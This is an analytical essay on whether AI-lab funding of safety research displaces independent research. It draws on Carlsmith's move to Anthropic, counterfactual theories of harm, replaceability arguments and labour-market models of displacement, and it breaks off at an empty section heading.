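# Crowding out and replaceability in estimates of the harm done by lab-funded AI safety research

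## How labs pay for safety research, and why that might do harm

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Much of its funding comes from the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known in the field as labs. Critics argue that this money does harm by steering research towards what suits the companies and by giving them a reputation for caution. Defenders reply that without it there would be less research, and that much of what remained would come from people without close access to the most capable models.

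The harm done by one more lab-funded project depends on what would have happened without it. The project may draw people or money away from independent safety work, meaning research for which no lab decides the pay, topic or publication, an effect economists call crowding out. If someone else would have filled the same post or paid for the same project, the post or project is replaceable and the lab's decision changes little.

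For example, Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was giving up a research post at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. He had worked there since 2019 and had come to lead a team investigating how much was at stake in advanced AI. At Anthropic he would help write the document that sets out how the company's Claude models should behave.

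Carlsmith's move to Anthropic takes one researcher from independent work and adds one to a lab, but the net loss and gain may both be smaller than that. If Anthropic would otherwise have hired an equally able philosopher from outside the field, the lab does about as much safety work either way. The work itself may still differ, because Carlsmith thinks he worries more about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee does, and the other philosopher might have written a different document. If Anthropic would have left the post empty, his acceptance adds a full post of lab work. Open Philanthropy, in turn, can find a successor, perhaps a recent graduate who would otherwise have gone into another field, or it can let the work lapse. Carlsmith might also have left for a government or another lab, in which case independent research would have lost him even without Anthropic's offer.

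The effect of Carlsmith's move is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The latter is called the counterfactual, or baseline, and nobody can observe it. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty concerned whether he might do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to publish his thinking on that point. Outsiders who want to judge the move therefore have to guess how valuable his other options were, which is the most important part of the comparison.

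### Four channels of support

The most direct way for a lab to pay for safety research is to employ the researchers. The lab decides which teams exist and what they are for, though a senior researcher may have a good deal of freedom within that. It also controls publication, on terms that vary. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his own work there, but he may otherwise write what he likes, including about AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. Carlsmith already had a public readership when he negotiated these terms, and a junior engineer may well get less freedom.

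Labs also pay outsiders, for example through fellowships. Anthropic's fellowship began in March 2025 with a first cohort of 10 to 15 people, who worked full time for six months without becoming employees. Anthropic's own researchers lead the projects, in areas that the company selects, and fellows go through a process that matches them to projects and mentors. So the lab largely chooses the topic, even though the fellow does the work and, if the project succeeds, is first or joint first author.

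OpenAI runs a similar scheme from September 2026 to February 2027. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI sets the priority areas, including robustness, the oversight of AI agents and high-severity misuse, and provides a stipend, computing power and mentors. Each fellow must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. Help Net Security doesn't say whether OpenAI must approve the work before publication. Even without a formal veto, a mentor who is also a co-author can delay a paper, and a fellow who hopes for a job at the lab has a reason not to object.

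With ordinary grants, applicants propose the projects and the lab influences research by choosing which proposals to fund. That influence can be large when many people apply. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that a $2 million programme for research on AI and mental health had drawn more than 1,000 applications.

**Model access, computing power and contracts.** Labs also support safety research in ways other than paying salaries. They let outside groups test models before release, on terms that the labs set. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given testers a "helpful-only" or base version of its model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and had capped the number of queries. Testers may design their own tests, but the lab decides what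 they can test and for how long.

Labs have the most control over publication. Anyone who tests an OpenAI model after its release can publish without asking. Results from before release are covered by a confidentiality agreement and need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in the report it issues with the model. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes its own high-level summaries of what outside testers find, and that it also has the final say. Review does not always alter the substance. OpenAI pointed to METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, which published its findings and reported that the company's review had not changed its conclusions. But a small contractor that depends on the next contract is in a weaker position than METR, which has a public reputation to protect and could complain openly.

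**Lab-linked foundations and employees.** The last funding channel is people and institutions whose wealth comes from a lab. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to two areas. One is technical work on what it calls AI resilience, led by an OpenAI co-founder. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* records no AI safety grants from the foundation in 2025 and estimates $250 million for 2026, compared with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving; both figures are rough guesses from public statements. Employees also give, and in the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee described a scheme in which the company matches equity that staff donate to charity. Under the scheme, relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on up to half their equity, and later staff get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter.

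With a foundation grant, the donor picks the recipient and the recipient usually picks the topic. A foundation has few product secrets to guard, so it probably has less reason than a lab to demand a veto over papers, and its power comes mostly from deciding whether to renew the grant. Whether such money adds to what other funders give or replaces it is a separate question. The arrangement is clearly looser than a salary, but a donor whose fortune depends on a lab's share price still has a stake in that lab's success. Much of the field is only partly independent of the labs.

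### How many researchers work inside and outside the labs

There is no reliable count of how safety researchers divide between the labs and everyone else. Several people have tried.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author listed every organisation they could find, including 70 technical ones, and guessed each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. For the labs, the author tried to count only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The count therefore leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety, such as an engineer who gives it a third of her week.

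Readers soon found that the technical list included one organisation twice and lacked several others. The author listed 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought the safety team had more than 40. Another noticed that the estimates for earlier years had all gone up since the previous edition, and suggested that the current figure might also be 50 to 100 per cent too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. I would not rely on that inference because, as the author explained, the new edition credits each organisation with its present staff in every year since its founding, which inflates the early years whatever the true figure for 2025.

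The best-known recent attempt to estimate safety staffing at the labs alone is a newspaper column, Olson's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. She called her estimate rough. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives her total as about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. The counts range from around 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. Mentat points out that the column does not disclose how she counted or how she defined a safety role. If her total mixes alignment research with content moderation and policy, we can learn little from it about research.

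Dividing 373 by 600 does not give a usable estimate of the share of technical safety researchers whom labs employ. The 600 already includes lab staff, but counts them under a much narrower definition than Olson seems to have used, and it dates from a year earlier.

The labs could settle their half of the question by disclosing how many people they employ in safety research. The Future of Life Institute asked them how many technical staff worked on each safety research team, with each person counted once and product safety (preventing jailbreaks, for example) separated from longer-term research. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three gave numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported "10+" staff, all working on immediate product safety.

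Outside the labs, counts of safety researchers can go wrong even when nobody hides anything. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) collects notes by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. One person held senior positions at four organisations. The contractor, who was paid to work on AI safety at the time, appeared in no organisation's headcount. Some organisations do safety work as a sideline. One incubator for young researchers devotes perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of its effort to AI risk, and any rule for including it will look arbitrary. MATS is expected to publish the full results later in 2026.

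These sources support only rough estimates. The labs employ hundreds of safety staff, most of them at a few companies, and there are probably hundreds of technical researchers outside the labs too. Any figure for the labs' share that claims to be accurate to the nearest ten per cent is a guess.

### The harms alleged and the benefits claimed

The first criticism is that labs steer research topics towards their commercial needs. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, by ARM Fund, which supports researchers outside the labs, complained that labs favour work that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous capabilities, and neglect alignment theory and adversarial robustness. The list is out of date, since Anthropic later made adversarial robustness one of its fellowship areas, but labs still have the same incentive.

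The second concern is muted criticism. ARM Fund argued that researchers outside the labs may find it easier to say that a lab is acting irresponsibly, and Carlsmith conceded that social pressure at work can restrain what people say even when their contracts leave them free to speak.

Lab-funded safety research may also do harm by giving people unearned reassurance. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that labs use alignment work to look safety-conscious, which helps them avoid stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers. A respected researcher who joins a lab can unintentionally add to this effect, because the public may see the move as an endorsement.

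The last concern is that researchers depend on one source of pay. A commenter on Carlsmith's post said Anthropic offers mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000, and much of a lab employee's pay comes as equity, which loses value if the company slows down. One Anthropic employee replied that this hardly ever entered their thinking. Another reader objected that people are poor judges of what influences them, which I think is fair.

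The claimed benefits of lab funding are scale, access and use. Labs can pay for more research than most other funders, and Anthropic presents its fellowship as a way to bring in people who would not otherwise have entered the field. Lab researchers can work on the newest models with internal access, though this applies mainly to staff. OpenAI's fellows get credits for its public API but no access to internal systems. Labs can also put results directly into their products. This was part of the appeal for Carlsmith, who wanted to work with the people most likely to implement the alignment methods he had been writing about. Lab funding isn't always necessary for this, since ARM Fund reports that some of its grantees went on to implement their work with major labs.

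Nearly all of these claims concern lab funding as a whole, but Carlsmith's decision concerned one job. Economists call the harm of adding one more job to those that already exist the marginal harm, and it can differ greatly from the average harm per job. A regulator reassured by a lab's 200 safety researchers will hardly be more reassured by a 201st, so one more hire does almost no harm in that way. But if only five people outside the labs could write a well-informed critique of how a lab instructs its models, a lab that hires one of them removes a fifth of those potential critics.

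This is why people who agree about the labs can still disagree about whether to advise a particular researcher to join one. When Carlsmith was deciding whether to work at Anthropic, he thought the company was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He thought his choice depended instead on whether his working there would do good.

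## What the harm of one more unit of lab-funded work consists of

Many moral philosophers define harm by the same comparison with a baseline that Carlsmith's move calls for. Under this definition, called the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, and the harm is as large as that difference. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, and Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defend the account. Even its critics Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, describe it as the most widespread view.

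When philosophers discuss harm, they usually have one person's welfare in mind. With safety research, the people who could be harmed are all those an unsafe AI system might hurt. Nobody can measure their prospects directly, so the value of the research has to serve as a proxy.

### Worse than before, or worse than otherwise

A simpler definition that compares things before and after the event fails, as Eggleston explains using a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. A doctor treats a terminally ill patient whose pain is steadily growing. The treatment also hurts, so the patient suffers more after it than before, but the doctor has plainly helped because the patient would have suffered even more without it.

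Lab hiring can crowd out independent safety research even while that research grows. Suppose independent research grows from 40 units to 42 in a year when labs hire heavily, where a unit is one full-time researcher working for a year. If it would have reached 45 without the hiring, the hiring crowded out three units.

Those three units never existed, and some philosophers doubt that preventing a benefit harms anyone. Hanna replies with the case of a thief who steals medicine on its way to a dying woman. She dies, and the thief has harmed her, though he only stopped a benefit from arriving. *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017) goes further and argues that even ordinary failures to benefit people can be harms, which it calls preventive harms.

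Whether the loss of a benefit counts as a harm depends largely on how likely the benefit was. Hanna discusses a proposal by Justin Klocksiem, another defender of the account, that we tend to call it a harm when someone steps in to stop a benefit that was on its way, but a mere failure to benefit when someone would have had to step in to bring the benefit about. Hanna thinks the details of each case matter more than Klocksiem allows, but the distinction is useful here. A lab that hires a researcher who already has a grant for an independent project stops work that was about to happen, whereas no independent work is lost when it hires a graduate who was about to join a bank.

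None of this settles whether the lab is to blame. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) separates whether a harm exists from who is responsible for it. A lab that makes a fair offer to a willing researcher may have done nothing wrong, even if the field is worse off. An event can also be harmful in one respect without being harmful overall. Eggleston notes that a parent who holds a struggling child still for a vaccination harms the child in one respect, but probably not overall. A job at a lab can likewise displace some independent research and still do more good than harm.

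Much disagreement about lab funding comes from the words "without it". Norcross points out that they can mean the agent did nothing, was never there, or did whatever was most likely instead. Suppose a lab spends $10 million on safety fellowships. Without the fellowships, the money might sit in the bank, the lab might not exist, or the lab might spend the money on training a larger model. If the larger model is the comparison, the fellowships get credit for preventing it, so they look better the more reckless the lab is.

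Norcross considers this absurd. He imagines a violent basketball coach who chokes someone but would have done something worse without his anger-management classes. Nobody would say that the coach benefited his victim. Eggleston agrees that the example defeats the "most likely instead" reading, but defends the account on the other two readings. A researcher deciding whether to accept a fellowship should still ask what the lab would most likely do if she refused, because refusing would bring that about, but the answer is a poor reason to praise the lab.

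Norcross concludes that no act is harmful in absolute terms, only worse than one alternative and better than another. In his example, a father's will leaves his son half the estate, which is less than the son would have inherited without a will and more than he deserved. Eggleston rejects the conclusion, but the example fits many arguments about labs fairly well. Critics compare the $10 million with the same sum given to an independent fund, while defenders compare it with no funding at all, and both may be right about their own comparison.

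Even an agreed baseline can branch into several possible outcomes. Pitcovski and Peet describe a driver, Ruth, who dies before reaching a junction where she meant to toss a coin to choose her road. One road would probably have led to treasure and the other to being kidnapped, so there is no single answer to how bad her death was for her. They accept that result, but object that if physics is chancy, nearly every baseline includes some freak outcome, and then almost no event is definitely harmful. Ignoring the freak outcomes creates other problems for the definition. But someone who only wants to make a good decision can weight each branch by its probability, and the freak ones will hardly matter. The jobs that Carlsmith might have done instead should be weighted in the same way.

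### Displacement harm and share harm

An added unit of lab work can do two kinds of harm, which people often confuse. Displacement harm is the loss of independent work that the added unit causes. Share harm is the effect of labs holding a larger part of the field, and it occurs even when no independent work is displaced.

In a hypothetical field, labs pay for 60 units of safety work and independent funders pay for 40. The labs then add 10 units. The displacement fraction, d, is the number of independent units lost for each lab unit added. If d is 0, all 40 independent units remain, and the lab share rises from 60 per cent to 63.6 per cent (70 of 110 units). If d is 0.5, five independent units are lost and the share is 66.7 per cent. If d is 1, the field is no larger than before and the share is 70 per cent.

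The rise in the labs' share of researchers to 63.6 per cent can matter even though the number of independent researchers has not fallen. A government that asks safety researchers for advice will hear from more lab employees, and a student looking for a supervisor will meet more of them. If most of the field works for a few companies, researchers are also less likely to challenge a mistake that those companies share.

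*Have we already lost*, a post from early 2026, claims that Anthropic employed the largest share of AI safety talent in 2024, weighted by skill, and now employs more than half of it. The post treats this concentration as necessary if the best plan is for Anthropic to stay far enough ahead of its rivals to use safer methods, but as bad if Anthropic is wrong about key questions, lets profit or status influence its reasoning, or cannot make good use of more people. So people who trust Anthropic's judgement may think that share harm is zero, or even that the concentration is a benefit.

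The post also says that the safety community barely exists outside Anthropic any more. One commenter called this an exaggeration because there are plenty of other organisations. Another thought that organisations without close ties to the company might no longer matter much in technical research, but still mattered in governance and policy. A single figure for the labs' share of the whole field can hide that difference.

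### The net effect and the break-even fraction

A short identity puts the benefit and both harms together:

Net effect per added unit = vL − d × vI − h

Here vL is the value of a unit of lab work, vI is the value of a unit of independent work, and h is the share harm of one more lab unit. All three must be in the same units of value, and setting vL at 1 is convenient. The net value of one more lab unit is vL, minus vI for each of the d units of independent work the field loses, minus h.

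Setting the net effect to zero and solving for d gives the break-even fraction:

d = (vL − h) / vI

If vI is positive, lab work does net good below this fraction and net harm above it. For example, if an independent unit is worth 1.5, perhaps because independents work on neglected topics, and h is 0.2, the break-even fraction is (1 − 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.53. These numbers, like the 60 and 40, are illustrative. The table applies them to the same field after labs add 10 units.

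| Displacement fraction d | Independent units left | Lab share | Net effect per lab unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 63.6% | +0.80 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 64.8% | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 66.7% | +0.05 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 68.0% | −0.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 70.0% | −0.70 |

At d = 0.7, the field has grown from 100 units to 103 but is worth less than before, so a larger headcount does not prove that lab money has helped. If d is clearly below 0.53, a more precise estimate would not change the conclusion.

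The answer is sensitive to vI. One commenter on *Have we already lost* pointed out that many worrying behaviours do not appear in small models, which makes technical work much harder without access to a frontier model. Someone persuaded by this might set vI at 0.8, which makes the break-even fraction 1, so lab work does net harm only if each unit drives out more than one unit of independent work.

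The table also simplifies by keeping h fixed, even though the lab share rises faster when independent work disappears. With 60 lab units and 40 independent units, adding one lab unit raises the lab share by about 0.4 percentage points if d is 0 and by one point if d is 1. If h is 0.2 at zero displacement and grows in proportion to the rise in share, the break-even fraction falls from 0.53 to 0.44.

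Only the harm that comes from the labs' greater weight among the researchers who remain belongs in h. Critiques of the labs that displaced researchers would have written are already counted in d × vI, and setting vI at 1.5 because independents can speak freely already gives those critiques extra weight. It is easy to count them again in h, because many people would say a larger lab share is bad because it means fewer independent critiques. At d = 0.2 the lost work is worth 0.3, and adding that 0.3 to h as well reduces the net effect from 0.5 to 0.2 and the break-even fraction from 0.53 to 0.33.

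### Hard cases

Suppose a lab's new team makes a nonprofit researcher's project redundant, and she moves from technical work to AI policy. The identity subtracts the full 1.5 for her lost research, but the actual loss is vI minus the value of her new work. If her policy work is worth 1.2, the field has lost 0.3. If every displaced researcher made the same move, the net effect at d = 0.7 would be +0.59 instead of −0.25. It would be worse than −0.25 if they all left to build more capable models, because that work would have a negative value.

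If policy counts as independent safety work, her move changes the value of what she does but is not displacement. Either way of counting works, but it is a mistake to treat her as lost when estimating d and then leave out her policy work.

Lab work may also have negative value. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and may bring forward the release of a system that is still dangerous. If vL is −0.3 and h is 0.2, the break-even fraction is −0.33. The work then does net harm even with no displacement, unless crowding in brings at least a third of a new independent unit into the field for each lab unit. Independents who work on the same technique may speed up capabilities too. If vI is also negative, losing their work is a gain, and lab funding does net good only when d is above the break-even fraction. Someone who holds this view should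 count the speed-up in vL and vI, not in h.

The identity is least reliable when h jumps. Suppose five outside organisations can test a frontier model properly and publish what they find. If one closes or joins a lab, governments can still get a second opinion from the other four. If the last one goes, governments have to rely on what the labs tell them, yet the lab share would barely change, because a small team of evaluators is a tiny part of the field.

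An average value of h can obscure this risk, but multiplying the damage by its probability includes it in the estimate. Suppose that an added lab unit has a 2 per cent chance of causing the field to lose its last independent evaluator, and that this would do as much damage as losing 20 units of lab work. That raises h by 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the break-even fraction to 0.27. Here h includes the effects on everyone else of having no outside check, but not the loss of the evaluator's own reports, which counts as displaced work.

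An evaluator can also lose its independence while keeping all its staff. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raised the worry that organisations of the kind Anthropic once wanted for oversight would apparently soon take money from Anthropic's own people. If an evaluator came to depend so heavily on that money that it could no longer publish what it liked, each employee's work would change from an independent unit to a lab unit.

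### Dollars, posts and papers

The same event can also give quite different values of d depending on what one counts, partly because of pay. The commenter on Carlsmith's post who put Anthropic's offers at about $550,000 compared them with the $184,000 that Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest-paid employee earned in 2023. The commenter then withdrew the comparison because the $184,000 came from a tax filing that covers only one of the funder's two legal entities. A pay gap is still likely, but its size is unknown.

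Suppose a lab pays $550,000 to hire a researcher from a nonprofit that paid her $200,000, and the nonprofit closes her post and loses the grant that funded it. The value of d, the amount of independent research lost per unit of lab-funded work added, depends on the unit. In posts, the lab gains one and independent research loses one, so d is 1. In dollars, independent research loses $200,000 and the lab spends $550,000 more, so d is 0.36. In papers, if she published three a year at the nonprofit and publishes two at the lab, d is 1.5.

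The nonprofit might instead keep the grant and spend it on computing power. Then d is still 1 when measured in posts but 0 in dollars.

These figures are all correct, but each has to be used with values in the same unit. With the table's values per post, the net effect of the original hire is 1 − 1.5 − 0.2, or −0.7. Recalculating per dollar gives the same total. But putting the dollar figure for d into an identity whose values are per post gives 1 − 0.36 × 1.5 − 0.2, or about +0.25, which makes the hire look beneficial only because the units are mixed. The break-even fraction also changes with the unit, from 0.53 in posts to 0.19 in dollars.

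Each unit also has its own weakness. Counting posts treats a new graduate and the field's best critic as equal, so *Have we already lost* weights its claim about Anthropic by skill, though nobody agrees on the weights. Paper counts miss a lot of lab work because labs publish some results late and never publish others. Lab pay in dollars can change with the company's valuation. If rising shares take the new hire's pay to $800,000, d in dollars falls from 0.36 to 0.25, even though she is doing the same research and her old post is still empty.

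## Whether researchers and posts would be replaced

A lab offers a job to Maya, who does safety research at a nonprofit. The effect of her decision depends on whom the lab would hire if she refused and on what she would do instead, which in her case is stay at the nonprofit. An estimate that considers only one of these can get the direction of the effect wrong.

As with Carlsmith's move, the lab may get its unit of safety work whether or not Maya accepts. Suppose its next choice is a software engineer from a bank. If Maya accepts, the nonprofit loses a researcher, the engineer stays at the bank, and the lab gains only the work she can do that the engineer can't. The fact that someone else would take the job is then a reason for her to refuse it. It is reassuring, as it is usually meant to be, only for people who would otherwise have done little of value, such as a researcher who was about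 to leave the field.

The lab's next choice may work at another nonprofit. If so, the lab hires one independent researcher whatever Maya decides, and her decision only determines which nonprofit has to find a replacement.

The displacement fraction d concerns a separate decision, the lab's choice to create the post, regardless of who takes it. Maya's acceptance can do almost no harm because another nonprofit researcher would have taken the post if she hadn't, yet creating the post still reduces independent research by a full unit.

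### From full replacement to partial replacement

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, popularized the idea that a worker adds less than she seems to if someone else would have done the job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate called Sophie who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs attract many applicants, and the next candidate might save nine, so Sophie would add only one life a week. If she instead took a high-paying job and gave most of her pay away, nearly all of her donations would be additional, because whoever would have had the job in her place would probably have donated little.

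MacAskill applied the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. If Sophie turns down an engineering post at a petrochemical company, someone else takes it and the company emits about as much carbon dioxide as before. A researcher who thinks labs do harm could say the same about a post on a lab's safety team. MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex. He left out the complications, which make up most of the difficulty in estimating d, because they did not affect his philosophical point.

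80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, used the replaceability argument in its early days, with the example of a surgeon whose 100 life-saving operations someone else would probably have performed. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) later explained where readers had gone wrong. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. Anyone it does find may be much worse, since employers often say that good candidates are scarce. The candidate who isn't hired is also free to do something useful elsewhere. The argument implies that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not by how much, and a large harm could still be large after being halved.

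The organisation also apologised for sometimes suggesting that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and for using this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It worried that some readers had turned away from good organisations as a result. Given this correction, neither side of the debate about labs can assume an extreme case, whether that every researcher a lab hires is lost to independent work, as a critic might claim, or that every one would have been replaced, as a defender might.

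### Where a chain of vacancies ends

Comparing Maya with the next candidate covers only one step in a chain of replacements. If her nonprofit replaces her with Ben from another nonprofit, Ben leaves a vacancy too. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the Iteration Effect and argued that a proper analysis has to value every step in the chain.

If Ben's old employer hires Chen, a physicist who would otherwise have joined a hedge fund, then three people have moved, the nonprofits employ as many researchers as before, and the field has gained one researcher. If Ben's old employer finds nobody and closes the post, the lab's new post has led to the loss of one post in independent research, though at an organisation that the lab may never have heard of.

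Quality falls along the chain even if every post is filled. Suppose Maya's work is worth 10, Ben's would be worth 9 in either nonprofit job, and Chen's is worth 6. Maya's employer loses 1 when Ben replaces her, and Ben's loses 3 when Chen replaces him. The total loss of 4 is the gap between Maya and Chen, because Ben's work cancels out. Comparing Maya only with Ben would put the loss at 1 instead of 4.

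A little arithmetic gives the expected number of lost posts. Let a nonprofit have an 80 per cent chance of filling any vacancy, and let half of its recruits come from other independent employers. Each vacancy then has a 20 per cent chance of ending in closure and a 40 per cent chance of opening another vacancy with the same prospects. If L is the expected loss,

L = 0.2 + 0.4 × L

so L is 0.33. If no recruits came from other independent employers, L would be 0.2. If all of them did, L would be 1, since no new person could ever enter and every chain would have to end with a closed post. Where nonprofits recruit matters as much as whether they succeed.

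The best measurements of replacement come from ordinary labour markets. Schoefer and Mercan (2019), in *Jobs and Matches*, used a German survey that asked between 7,500 and 15,000 employers a year why they had opened their latest vacancy. In 56 per cent of cases the employer was replacing someone who had left. They also estimated, from separate data on West German workplaces, that one additional departure led to between 0.74 and 1 additional hires, nearly all within the same year. Using those figures instead of the 80 per cent would put L between 0 and 0.41.

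That range is probably too optimistic for safety research. Schoefer and Mercan limited the second estimate to workplaces with at least 50 employees, and many safety nonprofits are smaller. A small group may have won its grant on the reputation of the person who has just left, in which case it can't simply replace her with a stranger.

In theory, hiring by some employers can also increase hiring by others. The Philadelphia Fed's *Replacement hiring means job vacancies beget more vacancies* summarises a model in which a burst of vacancies at some firms leads others to recruit replacements, which for a time more than offsets the rise in recruiting costs. But a nonprofit that replaces someone who left has not grown, so a rush of job advertisements after a lab has recruited heavily may show only that nonprofits are trying to return to their previous size.

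Even a chain that ends with a newcomer may add less than it seems to. Schoefer and Mercan quote an objection by the economist Robert Hall to an older model in which the chain stops when an unemployed person takes the last job. Hall argued that if unemployment is steady, somebody else must be moving from work into unemployment, so the chain keeps going. Similarly, if Chen would have entered safety research next year anyway, the vacancy has added one year of her work to the field rather than a whole career.

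### A simple labour market

Whether chains tend to end in entry or in closure depends on how people and employers respond to pay. In the simplest model, all researchers are alike and pay settles at the level where the number of people who want to work in the field equals the number of posts. Let N be the number of researchers in the field and No the number at independent organisations. The supply elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work in the field rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity, η, is the percentage by which independent employers cut their posts when pay rises by 1 per cent. The labs' demand for other researchers stays fixed.

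Now a lab adds one post. To fill it, pay across the field has to rise by some small proportion, p. The rise brings εN × p new people into the field and leads independent employers to give up ηNo × p posts. Between them, the entrants and the people from those posts must supply the one researcher whom the lab wants:

εN × p + ηNo × p = 1

This gives p = 1 / (εN + ηNo). The number of independent posts lost is ηNo × p, so

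d = ηNo / (εN + ηNo)

The table applies the formula to a field of 100 researchers, 40 of them independent, with η set to 1. That value describes a nonprofit with a fixed salary budget, which must cut about 1 per cent of its posts when pay rises by 1 per cent.

| Supply elasticity ε | Rise in pay | New researchers | Displacement fraction d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
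| 2 | 0.4% | 0.83 | 0.17 |

With the illustrative values that gave a break-even fraction of 0.53, the added post does net harm if ε is below about 0.35. So whether the post does net harm can depend on how readily people enter safety research, which nobody has measured.

Holding the labs' demand fixed matters little when the loss is measured per unit of net growth in lab work. In the first row, if other labs employ 60 researchers between them and also cut back when pay rises, with an elasticity of 1, independent employers lose 0.32 of a post and other labs lose 0.48. Lab work then grows by only 0.52, so the loss per unit of growth is 0.32 / 0.52, or 0.62, the same as before.

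The size of the independent sector matters more. If only 20 of the 100 researchers were independent, d in the first row would fall from 0.62 to 0.44 because a smaller part of the field would be exposed to the rise in pay. But each lab post would then remove 2.2 per cent of the independent researchers instead of 1.5 per cent, so a lower d does not necessarily mean less harm to the independent sector.

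80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* works out how many jobs are created when one more person wants to work in an industry, which is the reverse of this problem. The answer is always between 0 and 1, and it is a half if the supply and demand curves are equally steep. If the labs' demand is fixed, the fraction of a job that an extra worker creates equals the fraction that an extra lab post destroys, because independent employers who readily hire more people when pay falls also readily cut jobs when it rises.

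For jobs in charities, 80,000 Hours suggested that an extra worker creates between a half and one job. People who badly want to do charitable work don't leave when pay falls, so the supply of workers is inelastic. If safety nonprofits resemble charities in this respect, d is above a half. But the range rests on a judgement about motives, and 80,000 Hours stressed that economists know little about these elasticities in particular industries. Supply may be more elastic in a field that can draw in machine learning engineers than in one that depends on people already committed to it.

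Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, described firms that hire every applicant above a certain standard and never find enough of them. He called this threshold hiring. When such an employer loses someone, it has no runner-up to hire, because it had already hired every suitable person it could find. If safety nonprofits work like this, η is effectively infinite and d is 1.

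One of Kuhn's commenters doubted that the effect would last, because an employer short of good people will probably lower the threshold in time, which brings the result back towards ordinary supply and demand. In the same discussion, Todd guessed that an extra worker usually creates between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job, a range that includes nearly every value in dispute.

### Why time matters

Displacement should usually be larger in the first year than after ten years. A lab can create a post in a week, but a new safety researcher may need years of training. ε therefore starts low and rises as students notice the jobs and choose courses that prepare them for the work. If ε rose from 0.25 to 2 over a decade, d would fall from 0.62 to 0.17.

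Employers also adjust slowly. A nonprofit halfway through a two-year grant may keep its posts even if pay changes, so η also starts low. If both elasticities are half their long-run size, d is the same as in the long run. Displacement is larger in the short run only if the supply of researchers adjusts more slowly than employers do, which is likely for experienced researchers and less clear for beginners.

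In the wider economy, by contrast, Schoefer and Mercan reviewed 15 studies and found very little crowding out in the short run. When governments temporarily subsidised hiring by some employers, for example, employers who did not qualify hired as many people as before. But ordinary labour markets contain unemployed people who can start at once. In safety research, many beginners are looking for a first post, but there is no similar supply of people who can run a research team.

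Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. Most research money goes on salaries and the supply of scientists is fairly inelastic, so a significant part of each increase in spending went into higher pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what the spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Firms without federal money also had to pay more, so the spending crowded out some of their research.

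The formula describes the same mechanism as Goolsbee's, with labs in place of the government and nonprofits in place of those firms. His percentages do not carry over, because the aerospace industry could not easily turn other workers into aeronautical engineers, whereas a lab that wants more people on its safety team can recruit from a very large software industry.

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied how American mathematicians fared after many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States from 1992. The newcomers were strong in some branches of the subject and scarce in others, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans who worked on the newcomers' topics with those who did not. The Americans whose topics overlapped became less productive, and more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped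 publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but there was no sign that they had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

If the number of posts hardly grows, an extra researcher mainly displaces another. By the same logic, when a lab hires a researcher away from a field with a fixed number of funded posts, someone who would otherwise have had no post should be able to fill the vacancy, so the number of independent researchers need not fall.

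### When applicants outnumber posts

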